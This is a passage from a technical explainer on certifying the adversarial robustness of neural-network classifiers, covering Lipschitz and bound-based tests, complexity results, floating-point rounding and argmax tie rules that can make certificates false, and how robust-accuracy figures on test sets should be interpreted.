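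In a deep network, a program can get part of this benefit with very little extra computation. The scores are usually affine functions of the last hidden layer, so the program can subtract the rival's weights from the predicted class's weights before applying interval bounds to that layer. This cancels whatever the two scores share in the last layer, but it doesn't account for how hidden units depend on each other. Suppose two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ + 1) and ReLU(x₁ + 2), with x₁ between −0.2 and 0.2. The second is always exactly 1 more than the first, but their intervals are [0.8, 1.2] and [1.8, 2.2], so interval arithmetic only gives a difference between 0.6 and 1.4.

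Bounds expressed as affine functions of the input preserve more of these links than pairs of numbers do. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, propagates such bounds through the network and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. SuperSimple, a much simpler 2026 entry, first attacks the network, then tries bounds of the same family without splitting. It returns "unknown" if neither step succeeds.

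### Lipschitz tests

A program can also avoid bounds on the whole ball by limiting how fast each margin can fall. Suppose that the margin over rival j has Lipschitz constant Lⱼ, so that

|mⱼ(z) − mⱼ(x)| ≤ Lⱼ‖z − x‖ for all z in the ball.

No point of the ball is more than ε from x, so mⱼ(z) ≥ mⱼ(x) − Lⱼε. The margin is therefore positive throughout the closed ball if

mⱼ(x) > Lⱼε.

If every rival passes this test, the classifier meets the strict requirement. If any rival only reaches equality, the test guarantees only the weak one. The test is exact for the original classifier with classes A, B and C, because affine margins fall at a constant rate in their steepest direction. For a deep network, Lⱼ must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, and the program usually has only an upper bound on that slope, so the test tends to be conservative.

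The cruder test of Brau and colleagues uses one constant L for the whole list of scores, with ‖f(z) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖z − x‖₂. The margin over j is the scalar product of the score list with a vector that has 1 for the predicted class, −1 for j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in the margin to √2·L·ε. The test is then

smallest margin at x > √2·L·ε.

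Its advantage is that the program needs only one constant, however many classes there are.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, by Leino and colleagues, uses a third option, with one constant Lᵢ for each class's own score. In symbols, its extra "not certified" output, written ⊥, is

f_⊥(x) = max over rivals j of [ fⱼ(x) + (Lᵢ + Lⱼ)ε ].

This is the highest score that any rival could reach if both scores changed as much as possible in its favour. The constants hold for the whole input space, so the program can compute them in advance, and checking an input takes little more computation than running the network on it.

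The extra output also makes the test part of training. Training treats ⊥ as a class that is never correct, so the usual loss penalises even correct classifications whose lead is too small.

Adding 5x₁ to every score separates the three tests:

| Constant used | ℓ2 radius, original scores | ℓ2 radius with 5x₁ added |
|---|---|---|
| One per pair of classes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One per class, added together | 0.4 | 0.097 |
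| √2 times one joint constant | 0.141 | 0.063 |

The per-pair constants do not change because the shared term cancels. The per-class constants were exact for the original scores only because A's score was constant. With the shared term, the per-class constants are about 5 for A, 5.32 for B and 8.94 for C. At ε = 0.2, the ⊥ output at the origin is about 3.06, above A's score of 2, so the network returns "not certified" although it is robust there up to ε = 0.4. Training with ⊥ should discourage such shared terms, since they raise the constants without improving any prediction.

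A joint constant sometimes gives a tighter bound than per-class constants on how fast the difference between two scores can change. For two classes with scores x₁ and x₂, each score has constant 1, so adding the per-class constants gives a bound of 2. The joint constant is also 1, and multiplying it by √2 gives a bound of about 1.41. This bound is tight, because √2 is the maximum rate at which x₁ − x₂ can change.

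### How hard the check is

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks. They also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a short proof of "yes", and the NP-complete problems are the hardest among them. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer. Deciding whether a counterexample to robustness exists is a problem of this type. The network is robust when the answer is "no", so deciding robustness is in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.

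Wurm proves that checking robustness is in co-NP under three assumptions: the weights are rational numbers, the activation functions are piecewise linear (as ReLU is), and the ball uses ℓ1 or ℓ∞. The short proof of non-robustness consists of the linear piece that each hidden unit is on at the counterexample and the rival class that wins there. Once the pieces are fixed, the whole network is affine, so the ball, the boundaries of the pieces and the condition that the rival wins all become linear inequalities. A computer can decide in polynomial time whether they have a common solution. Using the counterexample itself as the proof would first require showing that its coordinates can be written down briefly.

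The one-unit network with scores 0 and −max(0, 1 − x) illustrates the procedure. It predicts class 1 at x = 0, and we check the ball of radius 2 around that point. If the unit is active, then x ≤ 1 and class 2 scores x − 1. If it is inactive, then x ≥ 1 and class 2 scores 0. Under the strict requirement, a counterexample is any input where class 2 scores at least 0, which gives x = 1 in the active case and every x from 1 to 2 in the inactive case. Under the weak requirement, class 2 would have to score above 0, which happens in neither case. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ cases, but a short proof that a counterexample exists needs only one of them.

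The tie convention does not affect this result. The inequality for the winning rival is "≥" under the strict requirement, which makes the system an ordinary linear program. The inequality is ">" under the weak requirement, and under the lowest-index rule it depends on the rival. Wurm cites an earlier result that systems mixing strict and non-strict linear inequalities can also be solved in polynomial time. One way to show this is to replace each a > b with a ≥ b + t, where t is a new variable of at most 1, and maximize t. The original system has a solution exactly when the maximum t is positive.

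Wurm's argument does not cover ℓ2, because the condition that z is in the ball is then quadratic, but the conclusion still holds. Once the linear pieces and the rival are fixed, the program can find the closest point to x that satisfies the remaining linear conditions. Finding this point means solving a convex quadratic program, which can be done exactly in polynomial time. Comparing the squared distance with ε² then shows whether the ball contains such a point. If the conditions include a strict inequality and the distance is exactly ε, the program must also check that inequality at the closest point, which is unique.

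The assumption about activation functions matters more. Wurm notes that with an activation similar to the exponential function, the problem might become as hard as deciding whether statements about real arithmetic with exponentials are true. Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can always do this, and nobody knows the answer. If every unit is affine, there is only one case for each rival, and Wurm shows that checking robustness takes polynomial time under ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

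The co-NP result and Wurm's hardness proof, which depends on the weak requirement, together show that robustness of ReLU networks under ℓ∞ is co-NP-complete. A network from another of Wurm's proofs gives the same hardness under every tie convention. It encodes a logical formula with n clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. Each variable has an input between 0 and 1. From this input, the network computes one value for the variable and one for its negation, and at least one of the two is always zero. For each clause, the network adds the values of the three statements and caps the sum at 1. Its output N(x) is the total over all clauses. If the formula is satisfiable, N(x) reaches n at some input. If not, every input leaves at least one clause at zero, so N(x) never exceeds n − 1.

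Class 1 gets the constant score n − 1/2, and class 2 gets the score N(x). At the centre, where every input is 1/2, N is 0 and the classifier predicts class 1. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the centre contains every assignment of 0s and 1s. If the formula is satisfiable, class 2 scores 1/2 higher than class 1 somewhere in the ball. Otherwise, class 1 scores at least 1/2 higher than class 2 throughout the ball. Ties therefore never decide whether the classifier is robust, so a fast robustness checker with any tie convention could also quickly decide whether these formulas are satisfiable.

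These results are about the worst case. Unless P = NP, no program can answer every such query in polynomial time, but tools still answer many of them. In the main track of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 within the time limits, with no incorrect results. When a tool runs out of time, the user gets neither a certificate nor a counterexample.

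## Checking the claim against the network that actually runs

Most robustness proofs assume real numbers, but deployed networks compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and rounds off the rest. The 32-bit format keeps 24 digits, and the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, keep 11 and 8. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. In the 32-bit format, it is about 10⁻⁷ near 1, 1/16 near a million and 1 near ten million.

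A certificate that is correct over the real numbers can therefore be false for the program. Suppose a program adds 10⁷ to each score of the classifier with classes A, B and C, then subtracts it. Over the real numbers this changes nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds every score to a whole number. At the origin the scores are still 2, 1 and 0, so the Lipschitz test still passes at ε = 0.39. At (0.21, 0.28), which is 0.35 from the origin, C's score of 1.75 rounds to 2 and ties with A's. If C comes first in the list, the program predicts C and the certificate is false. If A comes first, the program keeps predicting A up to a distance of 0.5, beyond the exact radius of 0.4.

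Rounding two scores to the same set of values can make them equal but cannot reverse their order. The order can reverse only if the computation introduces different errors into the two scores. For example, if the program adds 10⁸ to A's score and then subtracts it, but leaves B's score alone, A's score of 2 becomes 0 and the program predicts B at the origin. Errors also differ between scores in real networks, because each score is a sum of different products.

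The computed scores are also no longer continuous, so the computed network has no useful Lipschitz constant. In the example with 10⁷, C's score jumps from 1 to 2 as 3x₁ + 4x₂ passes 1.5, however close the inputs on either side are.

### A certifier that ignored tied classes

Ties can also cause the certifying program to fail. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray examined the code that Leino and colleagues wrote for globally robust networks. That code certifies a prediction if the predicted class scores higher than the extra "not certified" output.

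To compute this output, the code raises each score by ε times a Lipschitz constant, excludes the predicted class by setting its entry to minus infinity, and takes the maximum of the rest. But it excluded every class whose original score equalled the top score, so it also left any rival tied with the predicted class out of the comparison.

Their toy network has one input, x, and two scores, 0.9x and −0.9x. It predicts class 1 when x is zero or more and class 2 when x is negative. The difference between the scores is 1.8x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.8. At x = 0.1, the scores are 0.09 and −0.09, and the "not certified" output is −0.09 + 1.8ε. The code correctly certifies the prediction for every ε below 0.1.

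At x = 0 the output is [0, 0], and negative inputs arbitrarily close to 0 have the other label. The "not certified" output should be 0 + 1.8ε, which beats both scores for any positive ε. The code instead excluded both classes, got minus infinity as the maximum, and certified the prediction at every ε. (The toy network has a hidden unit with weight 0.9, and the example works only if that unit has no activation function. With a ReLU, both scores would be 0 for every negative x, and the lowest-index rule would never predict class 2.)

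With three or more classes, a tie between two of them is enough to cause a false certificate. At (0.24, 0.32), A and C both score 2 and B scores 0.944. If the code excludes both A and C, it compares A only with B, and the margin between them has Lipschitz constant 0.5. The "not certified" output is then 0.944 + 0.5ε, so the code would certify A for every ε below about 2.11, although the input is on the boundary between A and C.

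Exact ties are rare among ordinary inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, but an attacker who knows the weights can look for them. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs that make every score zero in networks for CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The code certified the resulting outputs at any ε.

The fix is to exclude the predicted class by its position in the list, not by its score. The paper's certifier checks each other class separately and requires the predicted class to lead it by more than ε times the Lipschitz constant, so it rejects ties even at ε = 0.

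### Lipschitz constants that were too small

Tobler and colleagues also found two ways to make the same code underestimate Lipschitz constants. A layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix M can lengthen a vector. The code estimated it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM and rescales the result to length 1. When rescaling, it divided by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero.

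That small addition matters when the length is tiny. If M is a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one multiplication reduces a vector of length 1 to length 10⁻¹⁰. Rescaling brings it back only to about 0.09, and the vector keeps shrinking in later steps. For this layer, the code returned about 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, below the true constant of 10⁻⁵.

An attacker can enlarge this error without making the network less accurate. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the true Lipschitz constants stay essentially the same, but the code's estimates eventually collapse. At an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, the code reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42%. Attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 certified images out of 10,000 test images, so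 at most about 13% of the test images can be both correctly classified and robust.

The other underestimate comes from floating-point arithmetic. One example uses the scores tx and −tx, where t is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive 32-bit number with full precision. Their difference has a Lipschitz constant of about 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, but the code computed 0. It then certified every output at every ε, although the label changes at x = 0.

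Even without these faults, power iteration approaches the true factor from below, so stopping early gives an unsafe estimate. The verified certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, squaring the largest factor each time. It then bounds the result by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and takes roots to undo the squaring. For a diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 3, the true factor is 5, and the bounds after zero, one and two steps are about 5.83, 5.15 and 5.01. The certifier does this in exact rational arithmetic, so its own rounding cannot make a constant too small.

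### Counterexamples to exact certificates

The verified certifier still assumes that the network computes with real numbers. Murray tested whether this assumption matters in practice. It might not, because Lipschitz tests usually underestimate robustness, possibly by enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

The experiments used three of the earlier 32-bit networks, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one search, Murray used DeepFool to move a test image across the decision boundary, then repeatedly halved the line between the original and the moved image. The goal was to find two inputs with different computed labels, one of which lay within the radius where the certifier guaranteed the other's label. Murray stopped after 30 counterexamples per network and rechecked each in exact arithmetic.

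The counterexamples occurred at radii of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any ε of practical interest. The radii depend on the number format, and were about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ in FP16 and 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the 64-bit format.

A separate search considered only images with 8-bit pixels and used the standard ℓ2 radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. It ran a gradient-based attack from each certified test image, with 200 steps and five restarts, and set every pixel of each candidate to the nearest 8-bit value. It found no counterexamples on the naturally trained networks. This suggests that rounding is a minor problem for these networks at these radii, though the search could have missed some counterexamples.

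The result changes if an attacker controls the weights. Murray added a large constant to every unit in the last hidden layer, 10⁶ for MNIST and a few times that for the other two datasets, and used the output layer's biases to subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic the constants cancel almost completely, and biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, so the certificates barely change. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large values cause large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. The network's deviation from exact arithmetic grew by about six orders of magnitude.

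The altered MNIST network still had 98.33% accuracy, down from 98.40%, and the exact certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates (0.25%), compared with 204 (2.5%) for Fashion-MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. These counts are lower bounds, and every counterexample can be stored as an image file.

An exact certificate at a standard radius is probably a good guide to how the 32-bit program behaves for users who trained their own network in the ordinary way. It is much weaker evidence for a network from an untrusted source, because checking accuracy and Lipschitz constants does not detect this kind of tampering.

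### Adding a bound on rounding

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. For each rival j, the test becomes

computed lead at x − Lⱼε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

E_centre bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E_ball bounds it at every point of the ball. Both bounds are necessary because the Lipschitz constant applies only to exact leads. The proof goes from the computed lead at x to the exact lead at x, then to the exact lead at another point of the ball, and finally to the computed lead at that point.

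In the toy classifier, adding and subtracting 10⁶ instead of 10⁷ rounds each score to a multiple of 1/16. Each score is then off by at most 1/32 and each lead by at most 1/16, ignoring much smaller errors elsewhere. The condition for C is

2 − 5ε − 1/16 − 1/16 > 0,

which holds for every ε below 0.375. The computed scores of A and C first tie at a distance of about 0.394, so this is safe and only slightly cautious. With 10⁷, each lead can be off by 1, the two allowances use up the whole lead of 2, and the test fails at every ε.

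For a deep network, the program builds the allowances layer by layer. The rounding error starts at zero because the input is already a floating-point number. Each layer can increase the error it receives, and adds new error in proportion to the size of the values passing through it. The program also checks that no value in the ball can exceed the largest number the format can represent. The theory covers activation functions that do not round, such as ReLU, but not the sigmoid.

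The bounds can be much larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, a user can tighten the bounds by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the 32-bit values differ from the 64-bit ones. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each method certified. HIGGS is the tabular dataset from particle physics, and EMNIST extends MNIST to letters.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding bound | Rounding bound with measurements |
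|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the rounding allowance takes up more of the available lead. CIFAR-10 input vectors are about 207 times as long as ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses only 1.16 percentage points.

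The new certifier rejected every known false certificate. It certified nothing on the tampered networks at the standard radii, which is safe but means it also rejects images that may well be robust. The extra computation is small, taking milliseconds per input, and a faster 64-bit version of Gram iteration computes the CIFAR-10 constants in 19.5 seconds instead of tens of hours.

Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The main theorem assumes standard rounding of very small numbers, whereas TensorFlow replaces them with zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray gives larger error constants that cover this case, but without a machine-checked proof. In FP16, the certifier accepted no inputs.

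### Ties in low-precision outputs

Close scores are more likely to round to the same number in a coarser format. BF16 keeps 16 fewer binary digits than the 32-bit format, so the gaps between neighboring numbers are 65,536 times as wide. If small leads of different sizes are about equally common, rounding the final scores to BF16 makes ties more frequent by roughly the same factor.

Quantised networks may store each score as one of only 256 whole numbers. If one step represents 0.1 in the toy classifier, A and C tie whenever C's exact score is between 1.95 and 2.05. In the direction of the nearest boundary, they then tie at all distances between 0.39 and 0.41, instead of only at 0.4.

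Language models provide some direct evidence. At each step of greedy decoding, the model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and the highest-scoring token is output, so each step is a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes. Du, Khan and colleagues (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 2026) ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on identical hardware. Across six models and three benchmarks, the two formats gave different outputs for between 49% and 100% of prompts.

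They examined 100 maths problems in more detail with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The outputs differed for 59, and in 30 of these the top two BF16 scores were exactly equal at the step they measured. Those 59 cases include only prompts whose outputs differed, so ties may be much less common among predictions in general. Over all decoding steps in their experiments, the lead was below 0.001 in 0.7% to 1.4% of cases, so exact ties can have been no more common than that. At a rate of 1%, an output of 100 tokens would have about a 63% chance of including at least one step with a lead below 0.001, if the steps were independent.

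Du and colleagues used the same tie rule in both formats, rounding the scores to multiples of 0.001 and always choosing the tied token with the smaller index, but this had no effect on agreement. Scores that tie in BF16 can still differ in FP16, leaving no tie to break. Recomputing only the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic when the top score's lead was small raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of graphics processor. The benefit disappeared when the models processed eight or more prompts together.

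Search systems have a similar problem when they rank documents by score. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, tested ranking models in BF16 and measured how much reordering tied documents could change the results. For one model, a standard measure of how high the first relevant document ranks could vary by 38.03 points out of 100. Computing only the final softmax in 32-bit arithmetic reduced this range to 1.21 points.

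The usual order of the documents also inflated that model's result by 9.08 points compared with the average over all orders of tied documents. Yang and colleagues suggest that relevant documents tended to come earlier in the dataset, so this order favoured them. A lowest-index rule can distort a classifier's test results in the same way if the first classes in the list are the most common.

These studies show that ties in 16-bit arithmetic can be common enough to change results. They do not measure how often image classifiers tie. Ties are presumably rarer with ten classes than with tens of thousands, because there are fewer scores that could be close to the highest one.

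### What software returns on a tie

According to their official documentation, NumPy, PyTorch (*torch.argmax*), TensorFlow and JAX all use the lowest-index rule for ties, meaning that argmax returns the first tied position. Data APIs' Python array standard also requires this of *argmax*.

When scores tie, ONNX's `ArgMax` returns the first tied position by default, but the `select_last_index` setting makes it return the last. Version 12 of the operator added this setting, and the text of version 11 does not specify how ties are resolved. Two ONNX files with identical weights can therefore predict different classes for the same tied scores.

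TensorFlow's documented rule for ties has also changed. The documentation once gave no guarantee, and the page for the older function still gives none. TensorFlow's *Narrow down argmin/argmax contract to always return the smallest index for ties* changed the wording after its developers found that the function already returned the smallest index on several kinds of processor.

Software does not always follow its documentation. In the PyTorch forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of version 1.6 reported that `argmax` returned the last position when given four equal values. Another user recalled that version 1.7 had fixed this. The GitHub user catswe, in *[Pallas TPU] jnp.argmin/argmax returns last index instead of first index on ties*, reported the same problem in JAX code written for Google's TPU chips.

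Hardware and threading can also affect which tied position argmax returns. MindSpore, a machine-learning library, carries a warning that its argmax may not return the first tied position on Ascend chips. In Eigen, a numerical library for C++, the result used to depend on whether the program ran on several threads or on a graphics processor. The code change *Modify tensor argmin/argmax to always return first occurence* made the result consistent.

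A certificate that guarantees a positive lead in the computed scores, as Murray's does, holds under all of these rules. A strict certificate for the exact network does not guarantee this, because rounding can turn a positive exact lead into a tie.

### A short checklist

Before applying a certificate to a deployed network, a user should check three things:

- The proof and the program use the same arithmetic. This includes the number format, the order in which sums are computed and the treatment of very small numbers. Murray cites work on networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular summation order or precision triggers. Roy and colleagues also recommend recording the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB, which verification reports sometimes omit.
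- The proof and the program use the same tie rule and class order, and take the argmax of the same numbers, since rounding in softmax can create ties. Running the certifier on an output whose scores are all equal is a quick test, and would have exposed the error in the code of Leino and colleagues.
- The proof and the program use the same preprocessing. A radius of 0.3 for pixels from 0 to 1 becomes 76.5 for pixels from 0 to 255. For HIGGS, Murray rescales each feature by its standard deviation in the training data, so the radius of 0.1 would have a different meaning if the program used other data for the rescaling.

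## Which label must stay fixed, and what a test-set figure reports

A certificate proves that the label stays the same around an input. Even when the certificate holds for the program that runs, that label can be wrong, because a network can misclassify an input and everything near it. Whether a robustness claim covers correctness depends on which label it holds fixed. This can be the label predicted at the centre, the true class of the input, or some unspecified class.

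### The predicted label, the true label and any label

Wurm's two properties cover all of these cases. One fixes a class j in advance, which can be the predicted class or the true one. The other, "arbitrary" classification robustness, holds if some class j is the argmax throughout the ball.

When there are no ties, the arbitrary version is the same as label invariance, because the ball contains its centre. With ties, the two can differ, because Wurm's proofs allow a shared top score. For example, with the scores max(0, x) and max(0, 2x) on the ball of radius 1 around 0, class 2 has the top score at every point, alone or tied, so the arbitrary property holds. Under the lowest-index rule, however, the label changes from 1 to 2 as x becomes positive. If the same two classes tie at every point of a ball, both qualify as j.

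Wurm keeps the two properties apart because finding the prediction at the centre can itself be hard with some activation functions. Wurm also shows how to convert each question into the other. To answer the arbitrary question, a program can test every class in turn. To answer the question about a named class j, it can build a new network with three outputs:

0,  g(x) − (2/δ)·ReLU(x₁ − c₁),  g(x) − (2/δ)·ReLU(c₁ − x₁).

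Here c is the centre, δ is a positive number below ε, and g(x) is the total amount by which other scores exceed j's, capped at 1. The second output is at most −1 when x₁ is δ above c₁, and the third is at most −1 when x₁ is δ below it. Neither can be the top score throughout the ball, so only the first output can. At every point, at least one of the other two equals g(x), so the first output is the top score throughout the ball exactly when g is zero there, meaning no class scores higher than j anywhere in the ball.

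A classifier that gives the same answer to every input satisfies label invariance everywhere, at any ε. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it would be robust on 100% of the inputs and correct on 10%. Requiring the true class throughout the ball is the same as requiring label invariance and a correct prediction at the centre. A program can prove label invariance, but someone has to supply the true class to check the prediction. Nobody has yet labelled the new inputs a network receives in use, so a certificate for one of them can only be about the predicted label.

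### Accuracy, certified share and their overlap

On a labelled test set, accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly, and the certified share is the share with a certificate at a given ε. Verified robust accuracy is the share that are both correctly classified and certified. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which the network predicts the true class throughout the ball, whether or not any program can prove it. It is at least as high as verified robust accuracy and no higher than accuracy under attack. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues) lists other names for robust accuracy, including "astuteness", "adversarial accuracy" and "certified accuracy".

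The table gives percentages of test images for three networks from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. The last two columns follow from the others by subtraction.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy | Certified | Certified and correct | Certified but wrong | Correct but not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.74 | 95.40 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
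| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1 | 83.65 | 79.54 | 4.11 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 46.12 | 35.95 | 10.17 | 21.8 |

The CIFAR-10 network's answer is certified but wrong for about 10% of images. These make up 22% of its certified images, compared with about 5% for Fashion-MNIST and 0.4% for MNIST. A certificate is still some evidence that the answer is correct, because the CIFAR-10 network is wrong on about 60% of the images without one. Its low accuracy is partly due to its simple design. Tobler and colleagues cite a verified robust accuracy of 78.1% at the same radius for a more advanced 2024 network, but an unverified certifier produced that figure.

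Accuracy and certified share alone would not be enough to work out how many certified answers are wrong. If 57.7% of images are classified correctly and 46.12% are certified, the share that is both could be anywhere from 3.82% to 46.12%.

The same results can also give different figures under different definitions. Some researchers leave misclassified images out of the test set, which would raise the CIFAR-10 figure from 35.95% to about 62%. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes verified robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a method certifies, without requiring them to be classified correctly, which would give 46.12%. The paper also introduces y as the class with the highest score and later calls it the "true class", although the two differ for every misclassified input.

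The figure depends on the verifier as well as the network. In one of Maleki and Adibi's examples, a verifier that uses little compute certified 14% of the inputs to an MNIST network under ℓ∞, and one that uses more certified 22%. The second is tighter in principle but often failed to converge. An input needs only one valid proof to be certified, so they combined the two verifiers and certified 36%. They put the upper limit for this network at 48%, so its true robustness is between 36% and 48%. The gap is much smaller for the MNIST network in the table. Attacks left the labels of 97.46% of its test images unchanged, which is 1.72 percentage points above its certified share.

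### What a single ε hides

A comparison at one value of ε can mislead, because the ranking of two networks can change with ε. Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, report the robust accuracy of two MNIST networks under ℓ∞ perturbations. At ε = 0.012 the first network is slightly ahead, with 94.8% against 93.9%, but at ε = 0.04 it is far behind, with 40.4% against 71.9%.

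(These must be percentages of the correctly classified images. The second network classified only 935 of the 1,000 test images correctly, and 929 of the 1,000 training images, so it could not reach 93.9% of either full set. Counting its errors as failures would still leave it well ahead at 0.04.)

To avoid depending on one ε, the same researchers estimate the critical ε, or robustness radius, of each correctly classified image. These values form a distribution across images. Among correctly classified images, the robust accuracy at any ε is the share whose critical value is at least ε.

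Finding these values takes a lot of computation because a verifier usually checks one ε at a time, with a yes-or-no result. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, a larger study by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, searched a grid of 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399, running two queries at once. Because larger balls contain smaller ones, the result of one query often made the other unnecessary. The search recorded the largest grid value below the first counterexample for which the verifier found a proof. It averaged about 12 queries and nearly two hours per training image.

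They studied 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out any that a network misclassified. For 11 networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. With at most 100 images in each sample, the statistical test could easily have missed moderate departures from this distribution. They found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks. An image that was hard to perturb for one network was usually hard to perturb for the others too. For most of the networks they trained on attacked images, the critical values did not follow a log-normal distribution.

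Kielhöfer and colleagues summarise the distribution in a single number, the robustness margin. This is the largest ε at which a chosen share of correctly classified inputs, such as 95%, are robust. Robust accuracy instead gives the share of inputs for a chosen ε. In their experiments, they needed at least 200 critical values to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, or about 100 if they assumed a log-normal distribution, though that assumption is questionable for networks trained on attacked images. The margin ignores misclassified inputs and is infinite for a classifier that always gives the same answer, so it should be reported together with accuracy.

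A figure for the whole test set can also hide differences between classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues computed critical values for three MNIST networks, using 100 training images and 100 test images of each digit. One network correctly classified 96.8% of the test images for each of the digits 4 and 9, but the critical values for the two digits had significantly different distributions (p = 0.002). For this network, 33 of the 45 pairs of digits differed at the 5% level on test images, while chance alone would produce about two.

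For images of the digit 9, they also computed a separate critical value, the pairwise radius, for each wrong label. The distributions of these radii differed significantly between many of the wrong labels, which matters for claims that cover only the most harmful mistakes.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

Under verified robust accuracy, the true class at the centre counts as the correct label for the whole ball. If the ball also contains images of another class, the network must misclassify those images to score well.

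Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that overlap between classes limits certified accuracy. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of inputs and labels. It is above zero when the same image can belong to more than one class, as in their example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind.

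The paper uses two definitions of robustness. The stricter one requires the classifier to give every point in the ball that point's own true label. Theorem 3 proves that no classifier can meet this definition at an input with an uncertain label, since any prediction contradicts one of the possible labels. The robustness error is therefore at least the probability of drawing such an input. This bound counts an image that is a dog 99% of the time the same as one that is a dog half the time. On a synthetic dataset with two overlapping classes, the stricter definition reduced a network's certified accuracy from 84.24% to less than 10⁻⁷, which seems to be a problem with the definition rather than with the network.

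The second definition, which is the usual one, applies the true class of the centre to the whole ball. For CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255, Zhang and Sun calculate an upper limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy. The best certified accuracy they report rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. To calculate the limit, they need the probability distribution of each class. They spread every input evenly over its ε-ball, assign each point to its most likely class and spread the result again. They count points where the classes now overlap as failures, and add the unavoidable errors elsewhere.

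However, this formula does not give a valid upper limit for inputs drawn from the original distribution. Suppose two equally common classes, with class 1 spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1 and class 2 over those from 3.5 to 4.5, and let ε = 1. A threshold at 2.25 gives the correct label throughout every ball, so robust accuracy is 100%.

In the formula, the first spreading extends the classes to [−1, 2] and [2.5, 5.5], and the second extends them to [−2, 3] and [1.5, 6.5], so they overlap between 1.5 and 3. No original inputs lie in that interval, but the formula uses the interval's probability after the first spreading, which is 6.25%. The formula therefore gives an upper limit of 93.75%, which the threshold classifier exceeds.

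For images, Zhang and Sun have to estimate the distributions from samples. They use kernel density estimation, which spreads each sample's probability over nearby points, and this spreading can itself make the classes overlap. The 67.49% figure is therefore better read as a rough estimate than as a proven ceiling.

Robust accuracy still has a weaker limit of 100% minus the Bayes error, because an input can count towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels that input correctly. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error at 3.1% to 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which gives a limit of about 95% to 97%.

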